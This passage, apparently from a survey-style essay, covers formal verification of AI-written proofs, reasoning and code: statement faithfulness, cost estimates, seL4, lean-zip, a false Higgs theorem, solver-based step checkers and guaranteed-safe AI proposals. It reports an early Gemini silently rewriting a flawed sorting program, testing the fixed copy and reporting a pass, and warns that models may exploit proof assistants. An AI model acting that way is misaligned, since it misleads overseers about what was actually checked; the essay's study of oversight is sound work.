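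Experts can compare a formal statement with what the author meant, including context given only elsewhere in the paper. In Paper2Lean, they found the 24 unfaithful statements that had passed every automatic check. But experts also make mistakes, and the quality of their review depends heavily on how carefully it is organized. *Ground False* attributes the large differences among collections mainly to how they were compiled.

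### "Lies, damned lies, and proofs"

In January 2026, the LessWrong forum post *Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs* warned against treating formal proof as a cure for careless or dishonest AI output. The post, written by people who work on formal methods, argues that it is easy to define a concept so badly that a theorem about it becomes trivial, and that a model may prove something about a simplified copy of what it was supposed to check.

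They had seen an early version of Gemini silently correct ordinary software, with no proof assistant involved. They gave it a deliberately flawed sorting program and asked it to write a test for the program. Gemini wrote the test, but it also rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on the new version and reported that it passed. They also warn, in a section headed *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, that models may exploit the proof assistant itself.

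The usual reply is that an end-to-end proof leaves people very little to read. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that they would have to read a few dozen lines of definitions and final statements per publication. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) proposes the same division of work, in which the verifier checks the answer and people check the question. One commenter on the LessWrong post already writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are the commenter's own and, hopefully, random.

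The reply works very well for Fermat's Last Theorem, which can be stated in one line, but less well when there is no single main theorem. The papers in Paper2Lean had about 25 statements each, and Meta's textbook had 340 target theorems and definitions. Gloeckle and colleagues only spot-checked the key ones and accept that some of the others may be unfaithful translations.

According to the post, some statements also have to be long. A useful theorem about a reactor's control software may need to describe the compiler, the chip and the physics of the reactor. The more of this the statement includes, the more a person has to review, and reviewing the statement may be as hard as reviewing the code would have been.

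Nor does the reply help an overseer who needs to find the first wrong step and therefore depends on the translation of every step.

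## What formal checking costs

Formal checking takes five kinds of work: translating the informal text, proving the translated statements, running the checker, reading the statements to see that they say what the author meant, and keeping finished proofs working as the software changes. In 2026, AI models took over most of the translating and proving. Several projects reported how many tokens this used, but hardly anyone has reported how many hours people spent reading the statements.

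### How much longer a formal proof is

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal one. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built one of the first proof checkers in the late 1960s. Around 2000, Freek Wiedijk measured the factor for several texts and found values of about 4. He compressed the formal and informal versions before comparing them, so that long names and indentation would count for less.

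Recent projects usually report pages and lines of code instead of file sizes. If a page of mathematics has about 45 lines, dividing the number of formal lines per page by 45 gives a rough de Bruijn factor:

| Formal proof | Informal pages | Formal lines | Lines per page | Rough factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's combinatorics textbook | 500 | 130,000 | 260 | 6 |
| Paper2Lean's 20 papers | 411 | 110,910 | 270 | 6 |
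| Feit–Thompson theorem | 255 | 170,000 | 670 | 15 |
| Sphere packing | 40 | 200,000 | 5,000 | 110 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 | 13 million | 100,000 | 2,200 |

The sphere packing figures come from Gloeckle and colleagues. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives the length of Wiles's proof as 129 pages, but Wiles relied on thousands of pages of earlier work, and Claude had to formalize most of that too. The factor of 2,200 therefore reflects the background missing from Mathlib much more than the level of detail Lean requires. The factor is close to Wiedijk's where a library already covers most of the background, as for the textbook and the 20 papers.

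It still varies from about 2 to about 15 among the 20 papers. Two systems can also write proofs of very different lengths for the same theorem. Logical Intelligence's first disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture has 33,087 lines. Theo, built by Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, wrote a 14,831-line disproof that assumes the same two textbook theorems.

### From person-years to tokens

Before 2025, formal checking mainly required time from people who knew both the mathematics and the proof assistant. When Thomas Hales launched Flyspeck in 2003, he estimated that it would take 20 person-years, or $2 million at $100,000 per person-year. The team finished 11 years later. Gonthier's team spent six years on the Feit–Thompson theorem. Their report has 15 authors, so the total can't have been much more than 90 person-years, and it was probably far less because few of them worked on it full time.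 The Liquid Tensor Experiment took about 18 months. Buzzard has a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem.

AI agents need much less time. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), about a famous result in quantum computing, reports 126,367 lines of Lean in 110 days. Meta's agents wrote slightly more than that in a week.

Meta's project used 83 billion input tokens and 561 million output tokens, which Gloeckle and colleagues estimate cost about $100,000, or $200 a page. They had to estimate because their logs don't record how much of the input came from a cache. This affects the price because an agent's model reads the whole dialogue so far at every turn. The provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text still in the cache, but twice the normal price to store it there.

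Suppose that each turn adds m tokens to a dialogue of T turns. Without a cache, the model reads

mT(T + 1)/2

tokens at the full price. With a cache, the input costs as much as

0.1 × mT(T + 1)/2 + 3mT

tokens at the full price, where 3mT covers reading each new piece of text once and storing it. The average dialogue had about 55 turns. This gives 1,540m without a cache and 319m with one, so caching cuts the input bill to about 21%, from $416,000 to $86,000. Output adds $14,000 either way.

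This calculation treats every dialogue as average. The agents that read the most also had the longest dialogues, which gain the most from caching. Applying the formula separately to each type of agent lowers the total to about $91,000.

Much of this money was wasted. About half of the input tokens went to agents that never resumed after the system restarted, and agents whose work reached the final version used only about 20% of the tokens. Gloeckle and colleagues think they could cut the cost by a factor of 3 to 10, to between $20 and $70 a page, without better models.

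### List prices and subscriptions

Several groups have formalized research papers using ordinary subscriptions and calculated what the same tokens would have cost at list prices. Theo formalized the main theorems of seven papers. The cheapest, on covering graphs with cycles, would have cost $438, and the most expensive, on telling apart two overlapping bell curves, would have cost $4,527. All seven would have cost $13,681, but Soltani Moakhar and colleagues paid about $1,200 for six months of a $200 monthly subscription. They attribute the gap to pricing, since the computation is the same.

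These figures don't cover everything in the papers. Theo proved two of the seven from Lean's standard axioms alone. For the other five, it needed extra assumptions, most of which are results the papers cite. One assumption is a bound from a conference paper. Theo couldn't prove the bound by the published argument because that argument relies on a lemma to which Theo found a counterexample.

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library for research on economics and computation. By early June, the project had used 22.8 billion tokens, worth $16,416 at list prices, on 13 finished papers and about five unfinished ones. That is between $900 and $1,300 per paper, depending on how one counts the unfinished work. This estimate may be too low, because Garg often used a fast mode that roughly doubles the price. On a $200-a-month subscription, one paper takes about a week's quota, or roughly $50.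 OpenAI gave Garg the subscription for free.

Bai and colleagues report only token counts for Paper2Lean. Its 20 papers took 2.2 billion tokens, ranging from 11 million for a nine-page paper to 275 million for a 30-page one. On the three papers with separate figures for translating and proving, GPT-5.6-Terra used about 22% of its tokens for translating and the rest for proving. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 18% fewer tokens than GPT-5.6-Terra for translating but 3.4 times as many for proving, so a model that uses fewer tokens for one task may use more for the other.

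Anthropic says that Claude used about six billion output tokens for the Fermat proof. The Next Web estimated their cost at $300,000, using a comparable model's list price of $50 per million. It compared this with Buzzard's £1 million grant, but stressed that nobody paid that price for an internal model. The estimate also leaves out input tokens. Output made up only about 14% of the estimated cost of Meta's project and 13% of Garg's. If its share was similar for the Fermat proof, the full run would have cost over $2 million at list prices, which is more than the grant.

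Smaller projects can be much cheaper. Anthropic researchers used agents on three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents finished in three days.

### Why the cost per page depends on the library

Suppose formalizing costs $200 a page, and a 20-page paper relies on 300 pages of textbook material that the library lacks. Formalizing all 320 pages costs $64,000, or $3,200 for each page of the paper. If the textbook material is then added to the library, the next 20-page paper that relies on it costs only $4,000 to formalize.

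The published accounts are consistent with the idea that a library of formalized background material reduces the computation each paper needs. Bai and colleagues formalized part of a textbook as background before running Paper2Lean on their papers. Each paper then took an average of 111 million tokens, compared with about 1.3 billion for Garg's and 2.1 billion for Theo's. The library explains only part of this gap, because the systems, models and papers also differed and the 111 million excludes the tokens used to formalize the textbook.

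*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports that Mathlib lacked much of the geometric analysis the proof needed when the project began. The complete version of the unit distance disproof, which also proves the two missing textbook theorems, is about 80 times as long as Theo's. Assuming those theorems instead saves this work but gives experts more to read.

Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that the shared background of modern mathematics would fill 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. At $100,000 each, formalizing them would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. The savings they expect might lower that to between $10 million and $330 million. After that, the cost of formalizing a new paper should depend mainly on its own length.

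This works only if later projects can use what earlier ones wrote. Research projects often define a concept just broadly enough for one theorem, which is why Gloeckle and colleagues would start with textbooks. Garg's agents move results that seem likely to be useful again into a shared library. By July the library had about 146,000 lines, more than half of them on probability, but it made up only 15% of the project's code. Garg hopes costs will fall as the library grows but has not yet measured a decrease.

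### Running the checker

A finished proof is cheap to check. The fastest kernel takes about a minute to check all of Mathlib. Compiling the source code takes longer, because Lean has to rebuild each proof before the kernel can check it. Buzzard found that the Fermat proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a machine with 96 cores. Claude allowed a night for the first full recheck. If such a machine rents for $5 an hour, a full day of checking costs $120, which is very little compared with the cost of writing the proof.

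Checking takes more computing time while agents are still writing, because they compile their work repeatedly. Lean also recompiles everything that depends on a changed file, even if only a proof has changed. Chen and colleagues designed Prove2Me to avoid this by keeping statements and proofs in separate files. Meta's agents shared one codebase across eight machines, where slow file copying made builds time out, and many agents lost their work. The tokens wasted because of a slow build can therefore cost far more than the computer time.

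Shortening proofs doesn't always make them faster to check. *Lean Pool* (2026), about an archive of formal mathematics that AI agents maintain, reports that one set of changes removed 12,515 lines. Memory use fell slightly, but a full build took 23.0 minutes instead of 21.8. A short proof can be slow to check if it leaves more of the search to Lean.

### Keeping proofs working

Unlike a printed proof, a Lean proof needs upkeep, because it can stop compiling when Lean or Mathlib changes. Anyone who only wants to recheck the theorem can avoid this by keeping the old proof and the old software, but the proof has to be updated if people want to combine it with newer work. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) describes one project whose maintainers had to deal with Lean's move to version 4, and the conversion of Mathlib that followed, while still working on their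 proof.

Duplicate definitions also need upkeep. Meta's agents defined the same kind of list of numbers separately in three chapters. They later wrote a shared definition and switched two of the chapters to it. The third had 8,000 lines of code built on its own definition, so they kept that one and proved it equivalent to the shared one. Anyone who changes either definition may now have to repair that proof too.

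Moving results into Mathlib spreads their upkeep over a large community, but its reviewers have to accept them first. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project of about 35,600 lines of code, finished in July 2025. About 9,600 of those lines are meant for Mathlib, and people were still moving them there more than a year later. In September 2026, Mathlib had around 3,000 open proposed changes, with more than 600 in the active review queue. It didn't accept AI-written reviews, and its reviewers were reluctant to read AI-written code because most of it is poor. The 13 million lines of the Fermat proof therefore remain outside Mathlib.

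### An estimate for one long trace

No published account gives the cost of checking a long chain of thought step by step, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. It rests on these assumptions:

- The chain of thought has 1 million tokens, the low end of the range for OpenAI's October results, and its conclusion depends on 1,000 steps. Finding those steps costs nothing.
- Tokens cost what Garg's account lists for GPT-5.5: $5 per million for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output.
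- Translating and proving a step takes 4.5 million tokens, Paper2Lean's average for one definition or theorem. The mix of input and output is the same as Garg's, which makes the average price $0.72 per million.
- The system leaves 13% of the steps inconclusive, the low end for Safe. A person settles each one in ten minutes and earns $100 an hour.
- A neural step judge reads 5,000 new tokens and writes 1,000 for each step.

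| Task | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the chain of thought | 1 million × $30 per million | $30 |
| Running the neural judge once | 1,000 × ($0.025 + $0.03) | $55 |
| Translating and proving | 1,000 × 4.5 million × $0.72 per million | $3,200 |
| Reading inconclusive steps | 130 × 10 minutes × $100 per hour | $2,200 |

On these assumptions, step-level verification costs about $5,400, which is 180 times as much as producing the reasoning and almost 100 times as much as running the neural judge once. Running the judge eight times would cost $440.

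The number of tokens per step is the weakest assumption. An average item in Paper2Lean takes more than 200 lines of Lean, while a simple step like "so a > c" takes one or two. In the Fermat run, Anthropic counts about 533,000 small lemmas inside the proofs of 29,511 theorems. That is about 11,000 output tokens per statement, or 32 cents at GPT-5.5's price. If output again made up 13% of the bill, each statement cost about $2.50, which is close to the $3.20 assumed here, but the mathematics was much harder than most steps in a chain of thought. If an ordinary step needs only a tenth of the tokens, translating and proving would cost $320, and reading the inconclusive steps would become the largest expense.

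The estimate also leaves out checking the translations. If a person spent two minutes comparing each of the 1,000 translations with its original step, this would take 33 hours and cost $3,300.

End-to-end formalization may be cheaper if the overseer only needs to know whether the conclusion is true. At list prices, formalizing the seven papers that Theo worked on would have cost about $1,950 each. Reading the final statement and 20 new definitions, at ten minutes each, would then take a person three and a half hours and cost $350. The total of $2,300 is less than half the cost of checking the steps, though a result that needs a lot of missing background could cost far more.

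An overseer can also save money by using the neural judge on every step and formally checking only the steps that seem most important or doubtful. Formally checking a tenth of the steps would cost about $540, but it would miss errors in steps that look routine, as human referees do.

### What gets cheaper and what doesn't

Cheaper tokens reduce the cost of translating and proving. If token prices fell by a factor of ten, the machine work in the estimate would cost $320, while the human reading would still cost $2,200. Human time would then make up 87% of the total, up from 40%.

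Better provers can also reduce the reading by leaving fewer steps inconclusive. No budget will settle a step that is too vague to translate, and even among the steps that can be translated, the last few are likely to be expensive. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compare the costs of several provers on 672 competition problems. Logical Intelligence's prover solved 500 of them at an average of $23 per problem. With larger budgets, it solved 637 at $54 and 668 at $68. If these averages cover all 672 problems, the first 500 solutions cost about $31 each, the next 137 about $150 each, and the last 31 about $300 each.

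People have to read the formal statements to check them, and projects tend to put this off. Garg built a dashboard that shows each Lean statement beside the original, but as of July people had used it little, and the project relied mostly on a model's judgment. Garg had not written any Lean and couldn't tell whether the library correctly defined Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options. Many of the library's intended users will be in the same position, so the smaller number of people who know both Lean and the subject will have to do the reading.

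A shared library reduces this work, because once an expert has confirmed its definition of convexity, nobody who formalizes a later paper has to check it again. Another project, also called EconCSLib, has a Lean expert write the main definitions and statements, and uses models only to help with the proofs. Its users have better reason to trust the definitions, but the library can't grow faster than its experts can write them.

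## Software, science, law and everyday reasoning

In pure mathematics, people can state a claim completely, and its proof rests only on axioms and definitions. Programmers can also say exactly what a sorting function should do, but they have to trust the machine that runs it. Physicists can derive the consequences of a model, but they need experiments to find out whether it describes nature. Lawyers and doctors often have to apply vague terms to uncertain facts. A kernel or solver can check reasoning in all these fields, but passing the check guarantees less when more of the argument is assumed in the premises.

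### Specification, implementation and proof

A verified program has a specification of what it must do, an implementation (the code), and a proof that the code meets the specification on every allowed input. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the specification is that the result is in the list and no number in the list is larger. The code goes through the list and stores the largest number so far. The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Here the invariant is that after i numbers, the stored number is the largest of those i. This is true after the first number and stays true after each new one, so at the end of the list the stored number meets the specification.

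Unlike tests, which cover only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every possible input, but it can't make up for a weak specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification that only requires the result not to be negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7, where 0 is the wrong answer.

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what they share. It is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel. *seL4* (Klein and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof in Isabelle that the microkernel's 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof has about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Designing and writing the microkernel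 took 2.2 person-years. Earlier testing had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144.

The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler by checking the compiled program against the C code. People still have to read the specification, which is about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the code. An operating system does too many different things for anyone to state its correctness in one line, as one can state Fermat's Last Theorem.

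### Programs that AI models write and verify

By 2026, AI models could write such proofs for small programs. VeriContest, a benchmark published in May, has 946 competitive-programming problems in Rust, with expert-reviewed specifications. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores of GPT-5.5, the best of the ten models in the benchmark's original tests. Given one attempt at each problem, it wrote correct code from a description 92% of the time and a correct specification 48% of the time. When given both the code and the specification, it wrote an acceptable proof 14% of the time. It did all three for only 5% of the problems.

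Five months later, writing the proofs was no longer the main difficulty. Serbanuta and colleagues, who develop a verifier at the company Asymptotic, translated the benchmark's programs and specifications into Lean, including 61 extra problems. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours, at a total cost of $1,792 and a median of $1.20 per proof. The agents could revise their proofs after reading Lean's error messages, so this result isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's single attempts. But with the benchmark's original verifier, Opus 5.5 also solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest proofs.

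If success on each of the three tasks were independent, GPT-5.5 should have completed all three for about 6% of the problems (0.92 × 0.48 × 0.14), close to the actual 5%. With perfect proofs, it would complete all three for about 45%, and most of the remaining failures would come from wrong specifications. Newer models probably write better specifications, but many benchmarks don't measure this. *P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks for verified code, and only two, Verina and Clever, ask the model to write the specification. DafnyBench asks only for missing proof hints. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model solved about 89% of DafnyBench, and all the tested models together solved about 96%.

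A verifier can accept most programs without checking that their results are correct. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun another group's system on HumanEval, a set of 164 simple programming tasks. The verifier Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no requirement for their results, so Dafny checked little beyond whether they were well formed and would eventually stop. Only 1.9% used a requirement from a separate specification.

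Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, in which every verified program must refer to such a requirement. Even so, 11% of its verified programs on one Rust benchmark and 15% on another failed hidden tests. The most likely reason is that the programs' specifications left out part of what the task required.

### lean-zip

A program can also fail in places its proofs don't cover. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a compression program in Lean. One of the main theorems they proved is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. A program that left all data unchanged would satisfy that theorem too, but lean-zip's proofs also cover DEFLATE, the standard compression method.

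kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it in April 2026. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, and had it search for bugs. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on altered inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two faults elsewhere.

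One fault was in the code that unpacks ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file can be falsely labelled as containing several exabytes of data, and lean-zip crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. Arithmetic on a 64-bit computer starts again at 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so when n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. The program could then write far more data than would fit. Every version of Lean up to that point had this fault.

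Neither fault contradicts a theorem about lean-zip. The kernel can check a theorem without running the program it describes, but anyone who uses the program also relies on the runtime, the compiler and the hardware. A working program therefore has a larger trusted base than a mathematical proof.

### A false theorem about the Higgs field

In physics, formalization has already shown a published theorem to be false. The Standard Model of particle physics has one Higgs doublet, a pair of fields connected with the masses of particles, and the two Higgs doublet model adds another. The model is stable only if its potential, which gives the energy for every possible value of the fields, never goes below some fixed value. In 2006 Markos Maniatis and three colleagues published a theorem giving the conditions for this, and their paper became a standard reference. *Formalizing the stability of the two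 Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) shows that the 2006 paper's main theorem is false. Tooby-Smith had chosen the paper because it seemed easy to formalize and unlikely to contain an error.

When the fields are not all zero, the energy is

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k).

Here K is a positive number that measures the overall size of the fields. The vector k has length at most 1 and roughly describes their direction. The theorem rests on the claim that the potential is stable exactly when, for every k, either J₄(k) is positive, or J₄(k) is zero and J₂(k) is not negative.

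This condition guarantees a lower bound on the energy for each k, but not one that holds for all k. If J₄ is positive, the K² term eventually outweighs the other, and when J₂ is negative the lowest energy is −J₂²/(4J₄). That value may differ for each k, and the condition doesn't prevent it from decreasing without limit as k varies.

In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1. Because k has length at most 1, k₂ must then be zero, so J₂ is zero too and the condition holds. But when k₁ = cos θ and k₂ = −sin θ for a small angle θ, the lowest energy is about −1/θ², which is −100 when θ = 0.1 and −10,000 when θ = 0.01. Although the energy has a lower bound in each direction, no single bound holds for all directions. The 2006 argument had in effect confused these two kinds of bound.

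Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later work. The error matters only for potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many authors consider only the K² term, for which the paper's conclusions are correct. Tooby-Smith also used Lean to prove a correct condition, with one constant for all directions.

Tooby-Smith knows of no earlier formalization that found a nontrivial error in a physics paper. The paper with the error was one of the first physics research papers anyone had tried to formalize, so there may be many more errors, but one case is too few to estimate a rate. In economics and computation, Garg has found minor mistakes and unstated assumptions but no fatal errors.

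### Whether a physical model is true

Only experiments, not the false theorem or its correction, can show whether nature has a second Higgs doublet. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, point out that even after Lean accepts a proof, physicists have to judge whether the statement expresses the intended physics and whether its assumptions suit the system they are studying.

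In one example, Krippendorf and colleagues define a particle by its velocity and a positive mass, and its kinetic energy as ½mv². Lean accepts a short proof that this energy is never negative. For a particle moving at 90% of the speed of light, the formula gives less than a third of the true kinetic energy, but the theorem about the formula is still correct. They therefore want formal libraries to include documentation of when each definition applies.

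A formal statement can also leave out the physics it is meant to express. *AxQM* (Yin, Taylor et al., 2026) gives the example of the textbook claim that an object accelerating steadily from rest travels a distance of ½at². A careless formalization can define the distance as ½at² and then prove that it equals ½at². A faithful one would derive the formula from the assumptions that the object starts at rest and has constant acceleration a. Yin and colleagues think physics is more prone to this failure than mathematics, because physics texts move freely between physical objects and the mathematics that models them.

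They also found a confusion like the one in the Higgs paper in the formal statement of a task from another group's quantum computing benchmark. The statement should say that an error f(m) is at most K/m for one fixed K. Instead it lets K depend on m, so anyone can prove it by choosing K = m·f(m), whatever f is. Formalization exposed the mistake in the Higgs paper because the proof didn't work, but this mistake makes the proof easier, so only a person or model that reads the statement can catch it.

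### Checking an argument about rules

Tax rules and medical abstracts don't come with formal definitions, so a checker has to find an argument's premises as well as test its steps. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does both with a language model and the SMT solver Z3. The Lean-based step checkers for mathematics can take many of their premises from a library, while VeriCoT has to get them from the question, a document or common sense.

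In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document says that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for a benefit, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. A model answers in several steps, one of which is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". VeriCoT handles each step like this:

1. A language model translates the step into logic, here as age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. If the terms it has used so far can't express the step, it adds new ones. If the translation keeps failing, VeriCoT marks the step as untranslatable.
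2. The solver tests whether the formula contradicts anything that VeriCoT has already accepted. If it does, VeriCoT reports a contradiction.
3. Otherwise the solver tests whether the formula follows from what VeriCoT has accepted. If it does, VeriCoT accepts the step.
4. If the formula neither follows nor contradicts anything, a language model suggests missing premises. Here it suggests that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The solver checks that this is consistent with everything accepted so far and that the step now follows, since 2023 − 2005 = 18. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT reports it as ungrounded.
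5. A language model can then judge whether each premise really comes from the source or is acceptable as common sense.

Later steps apply the rule from the document, and the conclusion that Charlie qualifies follows without any new premises.

The example also shows that the verdict depends on the exact premise. According to the paper, VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction if the model had written "at most 15". But the premise sets only an upper limit of 18, which is consistent with an age of 15 or less, so a solver would find the claim unsupported, not contradictory. To refute it, the system would also need a lower limit on the person's age, such as the current year minus the birth year minus one.

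### What a pass is worth

Feng, Weir and colleagues tested VeriCoT on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to logic puzzles with stated rules (ProofWriter), biomedical questions based on research abstracts (BioASQ) and questions about tax law (SARA). The last column of this table follows from the other three:

| Task | Right answers overall | Arguments that pass | Right when the argument passes | Right when it doesn't |
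|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedical questions | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

For the puzzles, where the premises are explicit and stipulated to be true, passing the proof check is strong evidence that the answer is right. For the biomedical questions, a pass makes a right answer almost no more likely. In tax law it makes one somewhat more likely, but about 85% of the arguments don't pass, and most of those have the right answer.

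When a tax-law argument failed, the researchers gave the model VeriCoT's feedback and let it try again. The share of arguments that passed rose from 15.2% to 25.2%, but the share of right answers rose only from 80.0% to 81.4%. On the logic puzzles, about 60% of the arguments passed after this feedback, but the share of right answers fell slightly. The feedback seems to have helped the model more with writing arguments that VeriCoT can verify than with finding the right answer.

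### A valid argument with a false premise

Suppose a patient's only allergy is to penicillins, and a model argues:

1. Any drug that isn't a penicillin is safe for this patient, as far as allergies are concerned.
2. Amoxicillin isn't a penicillin.
3. So amoxicillin is safe for this patient, as far as allergies are concerned.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the solver accepts the argument. But amoxicillin is a penicillin, and acting on this conclusion could kill the patient. The solver treats "amoxicillin" and "penicillin" as symbols without meaning. It would catch the mistake if the system had already accepted a list of penicillins that included amoxicillin, because premise 2 would then contradict the list. Otherwise, whoever judges the premises must catch the mistake.

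In VeriCoT, another call to a language model judges the premises. On the tax-law questions, this judge accepted 93.5% of the premises drawn from documents and 83.9% of those drawn from common sense. If an argument needs four premises from documents and two from common sense, and the judgments are independent, the judge will accept all six only about 54% of the time. These figures measure how often the judge approved a premise, not how often it was right to do so. The researchers acknowledge that VeriCoT can't guarantee that the premises are correct or that the formal version matches the original text.

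### Checking while the model writes

VeriCoT checks a finished argument. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step before the model writes the next one. Each step gets the score

λF + (1 − λ)V,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. F is 1 if the premises pass every check, including a model's judgment of the assumptions taken from common sense, and 0 otherwise. V is 1 if the solver confirms that the conclusion follows, and 0 if the solver refutes the step or the translation fails. It takes a value in between if the solver can't decide. If the step's score, or the average so far, is too low, the model receives the reasons and writes the step again. Since the score adds the two parts together, a valid step with a bad premise could still pass, depending on the weight and the threshold.

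The researchers tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems, using three measures each. Results improved in 133 of the 168 comparisons. On tax law, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 73.2%, and its share of unverified steps fell from 32.6% to 10.8%. Most of the gain came from the solver, since using V alone gave the same accuracy.

With LogicTrack, Gemini 2.5's share of unverified steps on tax law rose from 55.0% to 68.4%, and its accuracy fell by less than a point. On a set of logic problems called FOLIO, its share of unverified steps fell from 75.6% to 27.8%, but its accuracy also fell slightly. A lower share of unverified steps is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. LogicTrack uses solver checks both to choose steps and to measure this share, so some improvement in it is almost automatic.

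### How much the machine really checks

Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, measure how much of this work a program does and how much a language model does. VeryTrace translates an argument into a simple language with separate commands for assumptions, calculations and deductions. A program recomputes the calculations and checks for circular dependencies, while a language model judges the deductions. VeryTrace also checks constraints, such as "the robot never enters this square", using a program where possible and a model otherwise.

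| Task | Constraints a program checked | Calculations a program checked |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 10.8% | 80.7% |
| Planning a robot's route (largest grids) | 35.6% | 71.2% |
| Family relationships in stories | 0.8% | 2.8% |

The family questions are close to everyday reasoning. Suppose a story says that Ruth is Tom's mother and Tom is Sam's brother, and a model concludes that Ruth is Sam's mother. This is probably right, but Tom and Sam might be half brothers with different mothers. A model has to decide whether the inference is reasonable, because recomputing numbers can't check it.

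With Qwen3-80B-Thinking, VeryTrace raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 83.3% to 90.0%, or two more correct answers out of 30. The success rate on route planning rose from 60.3% to 89.3%, and accuracy on the family questions rose from 36.0% to 70.0%. But a method that only prompts the model to question its own answer reached 70.3% on the family questions, so the improvement there came from making the model reconsider, not from mechanical checking.

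VeryTrace extracts the facts and constraints from the question before it processes the model's argument, so that the translator won't leave out a constraint that the argument breaks. But the next stage adds any further assumptions it finds in the argument, and only the model that judges assumptions can reject a false one. In a separate test on grade-school mathematics, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. Zhong and colleagues hope to reduce the reliance on models by adding SMT solvers or Lean-style provers for more of the deductions.

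### Proofs that an AI system will behave safely

Some researchers want to use proofs to control what an AI system does in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose doing this with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish only that harm is very unlikely.

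Any such guarantee depends on the world model. Suppose the proof shows that the probability of harm is at most δ if the model is right, and the model is wrong with probability ε. Then

P(harm) ≤ δ + ε.

If δ is one in a billion and ε is 1%, the bound is still about 1%. Improving the proof hardly changes it.

Andrew Dickson made a broader version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a LessWrong essay. Formal proofs are about symbols and rules, and Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to derive strong guarantees about the world. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a model of everything it could do in the human body. Even with a good model, the verifier would need accurate data about the current state of the world. A buyer also couldn't trust a proof about a physical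 device without inspecting the device, since it may not match its description.

seL4 suggests that this problem arises even inside a computer. In 2013 its developers proved that programs running on it can't leak secrets to one another if the system keeps them apart, but their model of the machine left out timing. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre attacks, which use tiny differences in timing to read data that a program shouldn't be able to see.

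Not every safety guarantee requires a complete model of the world. The 2024 proposal allows models that represent uncertainty or make conservative assumptions, and a system can switch to a simpler backup if its observations stop matching the model. Engineers can also choose properties that are easier to specify. For example, they could try to prove that a DNA synthesizer's software accepts only sequences on an approved list, since it may be impossible to prove that the machine never makes anything harmful. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and someone would have to make sure nobody tampers with the machine.

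Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funded Dalrymple's approach through a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI. The program aimed at fairly well-defined uses, such as running energy networks, where engineers already have models and limits. These are more promising targets than a general guarantee that an AI system will do no harm.

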